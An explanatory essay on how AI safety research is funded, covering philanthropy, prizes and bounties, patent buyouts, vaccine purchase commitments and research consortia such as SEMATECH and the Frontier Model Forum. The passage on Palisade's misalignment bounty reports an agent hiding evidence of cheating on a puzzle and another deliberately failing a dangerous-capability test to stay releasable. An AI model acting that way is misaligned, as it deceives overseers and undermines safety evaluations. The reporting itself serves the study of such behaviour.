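Philanthropists give far more to AI safety than the companies do. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* calls Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) the largest funder in the field, and discloses that Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

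Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*) and was on course for $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Its staff expected about half of the 2026 total to be AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). That half, about $1 billion, is almost 18 times the combined size of the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent programme, although AI grants also pay for things other than research. A single $36 million grant to the safety organisation Redwood Research was nearly five times OpenAI's gift.

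So much money is now available that the shortage may increasingly be of people who can decide how to spend it. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new funding could take years to reach anyone for this reason. If so, a company's gift is worth more when it goes to a fund that has already reviewed its proposals than when it starts a new programme with its own application process.

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, could become larger still. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of that value. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

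Only part of this will go to AI research. The OpenAI Foundation also works on curing diseases, and its AI resilience programme supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 local non-profits, which can spend it as they like and needn't use OpenAI's products.

Employees of AI companies are another source of donations. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees who donate shares that have risen greatly in value also avoid tax on the gain. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that about $300 billion of new AI wealth could go to philanthropy over the next several years. Smith reports another estimate of $370 billion, which would fund roughly $40 billion of grants a year if donors spent a tenth of it annually. Both figures are projections, and donors have interests outside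 AI research. One campaign that approached AI company staff raised $2.3 million for farm animals.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on the companies' own success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes independent scrutiny as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Philanthropy can pay for groups such as Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to help analyse the Hugging Face breach. Redwood's largest known grant came from Coefficient, which isn't an AI company but has AI investments. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a promise of future proceeds from them.

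Donors who own shares in AI companies could lose money if the research they fund harms those companies. If a report on a dangerous flaw reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation's holding would fall by about $1.7 billion, some 40 times what it gave away in 2025. Employees face the same conflict on a smaller scale, and colleagues may also share a view of which research is sensible. Critics who want to halt AI development could then struggle to raise money even if nobody decided to exclude them. There is no good evidence yet on whether this happens, but one way to find out would be to compare how quickly funding grows for organisations that do and don't favour binding limits on AI.

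A fall in share prices would be a more immediate problem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter asked Claude, which put the chance at 10%, but the commenter thought it should be higher. A loss of that size would reduce the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion to about $33 billion, which would still be an enormous endowment, but small research groups that rely on gifts from employees might have to close.

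Another of Chen's commenters suggests that this may matter less than it seems, because a crash would probably mean AI was advancing more slowly and safety research was less urgent. That is right if prices fall because the technology has disappointed, but if they fall because competition has wiped out profits, the models will be just as capable. Companies short of money will then have more reason to cut their own safety work, just as outside funding dries up. Safety organisations could protect themselves by keeping a few years' costs in cash, and donors could help by selling some AI shares before making long-term pledges.

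## Prizes and bounties

A donor can give a grant before anybody knows whether the research will succeed, or offer a bounty and pay only whoever delivers a specified result. An inventor who relies on a patent also earns nothing until the work succeeds, but the money then comes from users, who must pay a higher price or go without.

A bounty suits a funder who can describe the result they want but doesn't know who could produce it. It also gives researchers a stronger reason than a grant does to produce that result, because they are paid only if they succeed. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, notes that researchers on grants may put in little effort or drift towards questions of purely scientific interest, and that funders find this hard to prevent.

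The funder of a prize can require the winner to publish the result, which makes it a public good. But a company that expects to earn $50 million by keeping a method secret won't publish it for $10 million. Bounties that require publication are therefore most likely to attract work with little commercial value, which companies also tend to neglect.

### Who puts up the money

Bounties don't reduce free riding among funders, because each of the five AI companies in the earlier example would still prefer that the other four paid. *The Political Economy of Patent Buyouts* finds the same problem among governments that pay to make inventions free to use. Some countries benefit without contributing equally, which makes such payments harder to arrange than patents.

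A forum post, *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?*, suggests collecting the money later from companies that use the research. Researchers would hold shares in a fund, and any company that used their work would sign over part of its returns. But if the work is public, a company can use it without agreeing to share its returns.

Offering to match donations can draw in other funders. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that the non-profit SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million in prizes for inspections in which AI companies help check each other's safety before they release a model. An independent auditor leads the inspection, and a rival company works as the auditor's contractor, supplying staff, computing power and AI models. The investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another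 $5 million. The total reaches $20 million if the others give $10 million.

### What a bounty needs

To offer a prize, a funder has to be able to specify the result and check it. *Prizes vs Patents* summarises a 1983 paper by the economist Brian Wright, in which prizes look better than patents when the funder can easily define or observe an invention's value, and worse when it can't.

Precise specifications can exclude good work. In the 1990s, the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that clinics in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99% accurate, take less than 20 minutes, cost under 25 cents to make and survive six months in tropical conditions. Kremer pointed out that a slightly less accurate test might be cheaper, faster and far easier to invent, but wouldn't qualify.

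Vague specifications leave the sponsor room to refuse payment, and researchers who expect that won't enter. A sponsor may also break a clear agreement. In 1802, South Carolina bought the rights to the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, within the state from its inventor, Eli Whitney, for $50,000. A year later the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested. The legislature reversed the decision in 1804. A sponsor can reassure entrants by giving the money to a third party in advance and letting outsiders judge the results.

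Entrants must also fund their own work until they win. The number who can afford this affects how hard each one works and how much of the work is duplicated.

### How many teams enter

A hypothetical prize offers $1 million for a safety method. A team that spends $150,000 has a 30% chance of finding the method, whatever the other teams do. If several teams succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

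| Teams | Chance that somebody succeeds | Expected winnings of each team | Gain to a team from raising its own chance to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 51% | $255,000 | $85,000 |
| 4 | 76% | $190,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | 83% | $166,000 | $55,000 |
| 6 | 88% | $147,000 | $49,000 |

Five teams enter, because a sixth would expect to win less than the $150,000 it would have to spend. If a team could raise its chance of success to 40% by spending another $70,000, it would spend the money if it had one rival, but not if it had four. Having more entrants makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, but gives each team less reason to put in extra effort.

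The fifth team raises the chance of success by about seven percentage points. If the method is worth $2 million to everyone combined, that improvement is worth $144,000, slightly less than the team spends, so its work is wasteful duplication. If the method is worth $10 million, the improvement is worth about $720,000, and even more teams would be better.

The sponsor expects to pay about $832,000. Five grants of $150,000 would give the same chance of success for $750,000, so a funder who knows five capable teams would do better with grants. A bounty makes more sense if the funder can't tell which teams are capable or whether they would work hard on a grant.

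Each of the five teams has only about a one in six chance of winning. A large company can take that risk repeatedly, but a university laboratory that depends on one grant after another may not be able to take it at all. Funders can help by combining a bounty with small grants for early work.

### Buying patents and giving them away

A funder can also wait until an invention exists, buy the patent and let everybody use it. The French government did this in 1839 with the daguerreotype, the first widely used form of photography. Louis Daguerre had tried and failed to sell his instructions, either to a single buyer for 200,000 francs or to at least 100 subscribers at 1,000 francs each. The government gave him a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner 4,000, then made the process free everywhere except England. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and other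 inventors were soon improving his lenses and chemistry.

Photography might have spread quickly anyway. Kremer also warns that making one invention free can drive out a better one that people still have to pay for. An English rival to the daguerreotype used negatives, as later photography did, but its inventor charged high fees and it lost out at first.

Setting the price is the hard part. Kremer proposed that companies bid for each patent in a sealed auction, which would show what it was worth to a private owner. The government would then offer the inventor a multiple of that value and put most of the patents it bought in the public domain. It would sell a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder so that companies had a reason to bid honestly.

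Kremer based the multiple on estimates of how much more an invention is worth to society than to its owner:

$$2 \times \frac{5}{4} \times \frac{4}{3} \approx 3.3$$

The 2 comes from studies that found the social return on research to be at least twice the private return. Kremer added a quarter because more people would use an invention if it were free. For the last factor, he assumed that a quarter of research money goes to wasteful copies of existing products, which makes original research worth more than the average. To be cautious, he mostly used a multiple of 2.

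The multiple also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders. If bidders know only that a patent is worth between $20 million and $100 million, they will suspect that an inventor who accepts their bid has a low-value patent. Without a multiple, they bid $20 million and the inventor keeps the patent. If the government pays double the bid, they can safely bid the average of $60 million, because the inventor will accept $120 million whatever the patent is worth.

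Kremer thought the main danger was that inventors would bribe bidders to bid too much. He suggested basing the price on the third-highest bid, which is harder to manipulate, and letting a private foundation try the scheme with medicines first.

This method would work badly for the AI research that companies neglect most. Nobody would bid much for a result in alignment theory, since it wouldn't improve a product, so a buyout price set as a multiple of the bids would also be very low. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, 2014) proposes basing the price on what happens in the market during the patent's life, but that requires a product that people buy. Patent buyouts are better suited to inventions that companies would make anyway and then restrict others from using.

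### A promise to buy vaccines

The largest experiment with paying for results was a promise to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, the Gates Foundation and the governments of Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia pledged $1.5 billion. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the program, describe how it worked.

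Without such a promise, a vaccine company faces what economists call a hold-up problem. Once it has paid for research and a factory, buyers can bargain the price down until the company can't recover those costs. A company that expects this builds too small a factory, or none. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows that the best form of promise depends on how close the product is to completion. If the product is nearly ready, the funder mainly needs to pay for factories.

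Companies that joined the scheme agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return, each received a share of the $1.5 billion fund equal to the share of expected demand it promised to supply, which was 200 million doses a year in total. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

By early 2020, more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The number of those lives saved by the promise is harder to estimate, because companies might have supplied the vaccine anyway. Kremer and his co-authors compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries were introducing at about the same time without such a promise. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine.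 At the slower rate, about 67 million fewer children would have received it. Outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* wanted further checks on how robust the estimates were.

Gavi, the international vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, published a final evaluation that was less favourable on research. The evaluators found no evidence that the promise had sped up the development of new vaccines. There were serious shortages in the first three or four years, and little price competition because a third supplier arrived late. But they found that the promise had increased supply and probably vaccination coverage, and had encouraged companies to develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs.

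The donors had chosen a vaccine already in late trials, so this is good evidence that a promised payment can get companies to produce more of a nearly finished product, but weak evidence that it can pay for a discovery. Kremer and colleagues think targeting products further from completion might do more good overall, but they expect politicians to favour closer ones, because companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder and politicians want results while still in office.

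### What AI prizes have paid for

AI prizes have been much smaller, and most have relied on people's judgement. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, offered rewards for examples of AI agents pursuing aims that their users didn't intend. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions in five weeks and paid for nine. The prizes ranged from $250 to $1,000 and totalled $3,750.

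Entrants had to supply the instructions they gave the AI agent and a packaged copy of the computer environment, so that others could run the same test. The organisers ran each submission, used another AI model to check the record of each run for bad behaviour, and chose the winners themselves. In the winning entry, an agent that was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating. In another entry, an agent deliberately got questions wrong on a test of dangerous abilities so that its score would stay low enough for release.

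All the submissions are public, so anyone can study them. But entrants could keep changing a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and the organisers didn't test variations. The collection therefore shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often it happens. The prize money came to about $13 per submission, so most people probably entered for other reasons.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, offered prizes for work on a much harder problem, which was how to train a model to answer simple questions honestly whenever it knows the answer. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the problem was unsolved in the worst case. For every method its researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which a model would give a bad answer even though it knew a better one.

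The contest attracted 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the organisation awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Some entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to its researchers, but most explored approaches the researchers had already considered. The contest also drew attention to the problem, but it did not produce a solution.

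Another contest paid for tests of AI safety. The Center for AI Safety received nearly 100 entries and divided $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences among eight of them, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. A panel judged how clearly each test assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the results. It would also be worth checking whether scores on the new tests simply track general ability, as Ren and colleagues did for older tests.

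AI companies also pay for reports of weaknesses in their own products. In 2025, OpenAI raised its highest reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to people who found ways past an experimental safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. Free riding is less of a problem with these bounties because the company that pays gets most of the benefit. But the company also has a good reason to keep the details secret, at least until it has fixed the problem, so these bounties add less to shared knowledge than Palisade's did.

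Judging takes time, and judges can be inconsistent. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging a three-day AI safety contest with 234 entries. The organisers expected each report to take 20 to 30 minutes, so reading every entry once would take nearly 100 hours. Schipper read only eight, and found that his standard had slipped by three quarters of a level as he read.

### Paying for a fault and paying for an explanation

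A reproducible fault in an AI model is well suited to a bounty. The funder can name the model and define the bad behaviour. Because the model may respond differently each time, the funder can also require the behaviour to occur in, say, eight out of ten runs. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim, and a researcher can estimate the chance of being paid before starting. The funder still has to decide which faults matter and rule out contrived cases.

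It is much harder to write a bounty for an explanation of why large neural networks work on examples that weren't in their training data. An explanation can be correct but trivial, or hold for small networks but fail for large ones. Experts may also disagree for years about whether it explains anything. A researcher would have to go unpaid for those years and then hope the judges agreed.

A funder can make part of the question checkable by asking for predictions. In a 2026 contest at Stanford University, AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, teams submitted programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers scored the programs on answers that they had never released, using the Brier score:

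$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted chance that answer *i* is right, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. A perfect program scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. The rewards are recognition and authorship of a paper.

A team could win such a contest with another neural network that nobody understands. A funder could exclude some empty explanations by asking for harder predictions, such as how a model's behaviour will change if its developers remove part of the training data, but would need to understand the subject well to know which predictions to ask for. The contest also wouldn't reward a researcher who found something important that nobody had thought to ask about, as Pasteur did with his chickens.

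Funders don't have to specify the result if they reward good work after it appears. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 for research on AI systems that accept correction. Harms had already awarded $27,000 in July and hoped to give over $60,000 more in December. Harms acknowledges that the awards reflect one person's judgement. They encourage new research only if researchers expect similar prizes in future, and researchers still have to support themselves until then. A grant seems better for a long search for an explanation.

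### Whether machine-checked proof helps

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. A funder could write down a theorem, leave the prize money with a third party and pay the first person whose proof passes the check. The funder wouldn't need a panel to judge whether the proof was correct, and would have little room to refuse payment. Such prizes suit alignment theory better than most safety research, because some questions in alignment theory are already mathematical.

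AI systems that can write proofs also make it easier to enter, so a small team could try for a prize that once required years of unpaid work. But the companies with the strongest unreleased models would have an advantage, and a bounty meant for outsiders might go to them.

A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is worth having. For example, somebody could prove that a neural network will make mistakes on no more than 100% of new examples, which is true of every network. The funder could instead demand a proof that a particular network will make mistakes on no more than 10%. Such a proof would be a real result, but it might depend on a calculation that applies only to that network and doesn't explain why others work.

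The theorem also has to describe the real system. A proof that debate between two AI models leads to the truth may assume a human judge who never makes a mistake. The computer would accept the proof, but real judges get tired and can be misled. Somebody who understands both the mathematics and the AI system has to state the theorem before the funder offers the bounty, and that work needs a grant or a salary.

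People also have to work out what a finished proof means and whether it matters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI's mathematics collection held 719 manuscripts at the time. Machine-checked proof therefore lets funders use bounties for more of alignment theory, but only for questions that someone has already turned into a precise and useful theorem.

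## Research consortia

Companies that want the same research can form a research consortium to pay for it jointly and share the results. Unlike the sponsor of a bounty, they don't have to specify the result in advance, because they supervise the work and can change its direction as they learn.

Suppose five AI companies each plan to spend $10 million on the same test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If they build one test together, each pays $2 million and together they save $40 million. They can also afford research too expensive for any one of them. And if they set the budget together, they can base it on what the research is worth to all five.

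A company that joins a research consortium also helps its competitors. If the research makes everyone's product cheaper to run, competition may force companies to pass most of the savings on to customers, and a member might have profited more from a smaller discovery it kept to itself.

### When joint decisions lead to more research

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when two rivals do more research by deciding together. The companies sell the same product at a price *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their combined output. Company *i*'s cost of making one unit is

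$$c_i = A - x_i - s\,x_j$$

where *A* is the cost before any research, *x*ᵢ is the company's own research, and *s* is the fraction of its rival's research *x*ⱼ that leaks to it. Research costs *gx*²/2, so twice as much research costs four times as much money. The companies choose their research first and then compete for buyers.

If each company chooses its research separately, each does

$$x = \frac{(a-A)(2-s)}{4.5bg-(2-s)(1+s)}$$

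If they choose research to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for buyers, each does

$$x = \frac{(a-A)(1+s)}{4.5bg-(1+s)^2}$$

Joint decisions lead to more research only when *s*, the share of research that leaks, is greater than one half. A company's research makes it a tougher competitor, but the leak also lowers its rival's costs. If more than half of the research leaks, the rival gains on balance, and companies that decide separately do too little because they ignore that gain. If less than half leaks, the rival loses on balance, so companies that decide together agree to do less.

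The table uses *b* = 1, *g* = 2, *a* = 17 and *A* = 8.

| Share that leaks | How the companies decide | Research per company | Fall in unit cost | Price | Profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Separately | 2.37 | 2.84 | 9.11 | 10.0 |
| 20% | Together | 1.43 | 1.71 | 9.86 | 10.7 |
| 80% | Separately | 1.58 | 2.84 | 9.11 | 13.1 |
| 80% | Together | 2.81 | 5.06 | 7.63 | 14.1 |
| 100% | Separately | 1.29 | 2.57 | 9.29 | 13.2 |
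| 100% | Together | 3.60 | 7.20 | 6.20 | 16.2 |

The companies earn more by deciding on research together, however much of it leaks to rivals, but customers gain only when the leakage is large. So companies' desire to cooperate is not evidence that they will do more research.

The 100% rows describe a consortium whose members share everything. If each member still decides how much to contribute, costs fall by less than they would without a consortium, because each can rely on the other's research. If the members also set the budget together, costs fall the most. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that later models give the same ranking.

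In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that results from general research are likely to leak to other companies more than results from work on a specific product. This makes consortia better suited to basic research. In AI safety, a joint budget could increase work on alignment theory or dangerous-capability evaluations, which any developer can use. It might reduce work on problems such as made-up facts in model output, which companies now try to solve partly to win customers from each other.

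The model leaves out a lot, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin acknowledge. It has only two companies, and their research always succeeds.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers that were losing sales to Japanese companies formed a consortium called SEMATECH in 1987 to improve how they made chips. The members and the US Defense Department each paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each.

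Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered how SEMATECH might have affected its members' total R&D spending. Spending should have risen if the consortium committed members to more of the research that leaks to other companies, or fallen if it saved them from repeating each other's work. They compared members with non-members among 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, controlling for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry.

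Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership in Sematech lowered a company's R&D spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or about $300 million a year for all the members in the sample. They concluded that the members had got the same knowledge for less money. But they didn't think this justified a government subsidy, because companies already have good reason to share research that saves them money.

Flamm and Wang disagree with this interpretation because lower spending doesn't prove that companies have stopped duplicating work. As the table shows, companies that set research budgets together may spend less simply because little of their research leaks.

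Sharing can also increase spending by making further research worthwhile. Suppose two companies each need preliminary research that costs 60 before they can start their own project, which costs 50 and earns 100. Neither will spend 110 to earn 100. If they split the cost of the preliminary research, each spends 80 to earn 100, so both go ahead. Their combined R&D spending rises from nothing to 160, even though they do the preliminary research only once. Irwin and Klenow assumed that SEMATECH's research replaced what members did themselves, not that it led them to do more.

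Members' R&D probably fell, but the $300 million estimate is rough. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and computer code but couldn't reproduce many of the results. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, came out as 0.01. They did reproduce another, of 1.53 points, and it hardly changed when they included only companies that made integrated circuits. A method meant to remove a statistical bias gave results too imprecise to be useful.

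The members evidently thought SEMATECH was worth the money. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. When government funding ended in 1996, the members kept the consortium going and contributed more than before. This suggests that SEMATECH no longer needed a subsidy by then, though it may have needed one to get started.

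SEMATECH is weaker evidence about basic research. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of its research money went to projects that its managers expected to produce usable results within one to three years.

### Japanese consortia

The Japanese government sponsored enough research consortia for economists to compare successful ones with unsuccessful ones. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 that began between 1980 and 1992. They counted the members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the joint research, and adjusted for what the members and the government spent.

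Branstetter and Sakakibara found that consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies and so could learn more from each other. Consortia did somewhat worse when their members sold competing products, though this result was less reliable. They were most effective when they focused on basic research. All three findings fit the theory, but the ratings of how basic the research was covered only 53 consortia. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since a company can patent more without discovering more.

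*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participation in consortia raised Japanese companies' research spending. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, seem to have cut theirs. The difference may be due to how members were chosen. Japanese officials often brought together companies that were not direct rivals, and on average two members competed in only about 17% of their markets. The leading AI companies work on similar technology, which should help a consortium, but they also sell similar products to the same customers.

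### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI companies already have a joint organisation for safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one seat on the board, which has no outside directors.

The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. SEMATECH's yearly budget was more than 60 times as large, even before adjusting for inflation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent $3 million on R&D about every 80 minutes. Apart from managing the AI Safety Fund, the Forum mostly helps the companies agree on good practice.

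In 2025 the Forum had programmes on biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks companies use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. It has since added one on nuclear risks. Its *Publications* page lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports published by the end of July 2026. Most cover definitions, danger thresholds or common practices. This work is useful because companies can't compare test results if they mean different things by "dangerous capability". But it is closer to writing standards than to the laboratory research SEMATECH did.

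In March 2025 the members signed an agreement under which they can share information about weaknesses in AI models, such as ways to get past their safeguards; about people trying to break into or manipulate the models; and about abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to design a weapon. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged security flaws, collections of successful attacks and improved safety procedures. The update gives no figures and no example of a model that became safer as a result, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

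Some of this information has to stay a club good, since attackers could use it too. In a 2025 brief, the Forum suggested sorting the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, for trusted experts only, and for the company alone. But a company may also classify a result as dangerous because it is embarrassing.

The sharing agreement is voluntary and doesn't set a joint research budget. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, members that share everything but decide separately how much to spend do less useful research than they would without a consortium. This probably matters little for finding attacks on a company's own model, since the company has to look for those anyway and can share them easily. It would matter more for expensive research into new safety methods.

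### A consortium that gives its results away

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web used to encrypt its connections. Some of the world's richest companies depended on OpenSSL, yet it had received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and about ten other companies pledged a total of $3.9 million over three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a consortium run by the Linux Foundation. Some of the money paid two OpenSSL developers to work on the software full-time.

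Anyone could use the improved software, including companies that had paid nothing. The members could tolerate this free riding because the work cost much less than another Heartbleed would have. They also lost hardly any sales by helping their rivals, since none of them attracted customers by having a better version of OpenSSL.

Some AI safety research has the same features. For example, a public test for dangerous biological knowledge would cost little and give no company much of an advantage over the others. A better method for making models honest would be harder to fund this way, because it would also improve rivals' products. Even for cheap shared work, the example is only partly encouraging, because the companies didn't start paying until the flaw had put all of them at risk.

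### When companies can rely on each other

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, argued that AI companies might all prefer to take more care but fear losing ground if their rivals don't. According to the paper, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when its rival doesn't, and gains little by not cooperating when its rival does.

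These five conditions fit into one inequality. A company does better by cooperating if

$$pU-(1-p)E > pT-(1-p)D$$

where *p* is the chance that its rival cooperates, *U* is its gain if both do, and *E* is its loss if only it does. *T* is its gain if only the rival cooperates, and *D* is its loss if neither does.

Suppose *U* is 10, *E* is 6, *T* is 8 and *D* is 2. The company should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than two in three. If the companies can halve *E*, that threshold falls to one in three. They could do this by exchanging research in small steps, so that neither has ever given away much more than the other. That is easy with reports of attacks on models, but much harder with a promise to delay a release, because a company that waits alone may lose customers for good.

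Askell and colleagues suggested that companies start with shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to oversight, reward those who follow safety standards, and correct false beliefs about AI development that make cooperation harder. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but noted that it sometimes doesn't. If companies can do just as well by arriving later, they have less reason to cut corners, and cooperation is easier.

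### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who cooperate also have to consider antitrust law. American courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that lose an antitrust case normally pay three times the damage they caused, but members of a venture that has notified the government pay only the actual damage. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop technical standards in 2004. The law doesn't protect companies that divide up markets, restrict each other's sales, or exchange prices and costs when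 the research doesn't require it.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks this law already covers much of what AI companies might want to do together, such as designing safety tests. Courts would probably allow most other joint safety research too. But Felstead argues that companies may avoid cooperating because they are unsure whether it is legal. In December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies now have less official guidance.

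The riskiest kind of cooperation is an agreement to stop developing AI when a model proves dangerous, because a court could treat it as a limit on output. A company has little to fear from antitrust law if it pauses on its own initiative or because another law requires it. Companies that agree to pause might have a better defence if an independent auditor decided when they had to stop, but they would still have agreed to hold back because of a rival's test result. The slower development that several AI executives supported in September 2026 would therefore be legally safer if Congress ordered it than if the companies arranged it themselves.

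Felstead proposes several changes:

- Congress could amend the 1984 law to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
- It could exempt the exchange of information about serious AI risks, as a 2015 law did for information about cyberattacks.
- The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines that protect joint safety research.
- The Justice Department could encourage AI companies to ask in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Companies can already do this, but apparently none had done so for a safety project by November 2025.

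Antitrust law doesn't explain why the Forum's budget is so small. The 1984 law protects joint research, and the Forum's members already exchange sensitive information under rules meant to comply with antitrust law. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Legal doubt better explains why there is no agreement to pause.

### How safety cooperation can become collusion

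D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered companies that cooperate on both research and sales. With the numbers in the table and 80% of research leaking, each company would do 3.40 units of research, more than the 2.81 when they cooperate on research alone. But they would also sell less, at a price of 9.44 instead of 7.63. Customers would pay more than they would without any cooperation, even though the product would be much cheaper to make. Each company's profit would rise from 14.1 to about 17, so companies that meet to plan research are strongly tempted to discuss prices too.

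Two AI companies might, for example, agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research. Felstead warns that this would be illegal price fixing even if they spent all the extra money on safety.

Companies can also cooperate to do less safety work. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the leading American car makers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, this danger arises when little research leaks, because deciding jointly removes each company's reason to outdo the others.

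An exemption for AI safety research should protect agreements to do research or share its results, but not agreements that limit how much safety work a company may do or how soon it may introduce a safeguard. Regulators could also ask for the minutes of joint meetings, which would be little trouble for honest participants.

The same concern applies to a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. A federal agency supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group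 Takes Shape* reports that the three AI companies intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to start by early 2027. Without such oversight, they could choose standards that they already meet and that smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

### Who is left out

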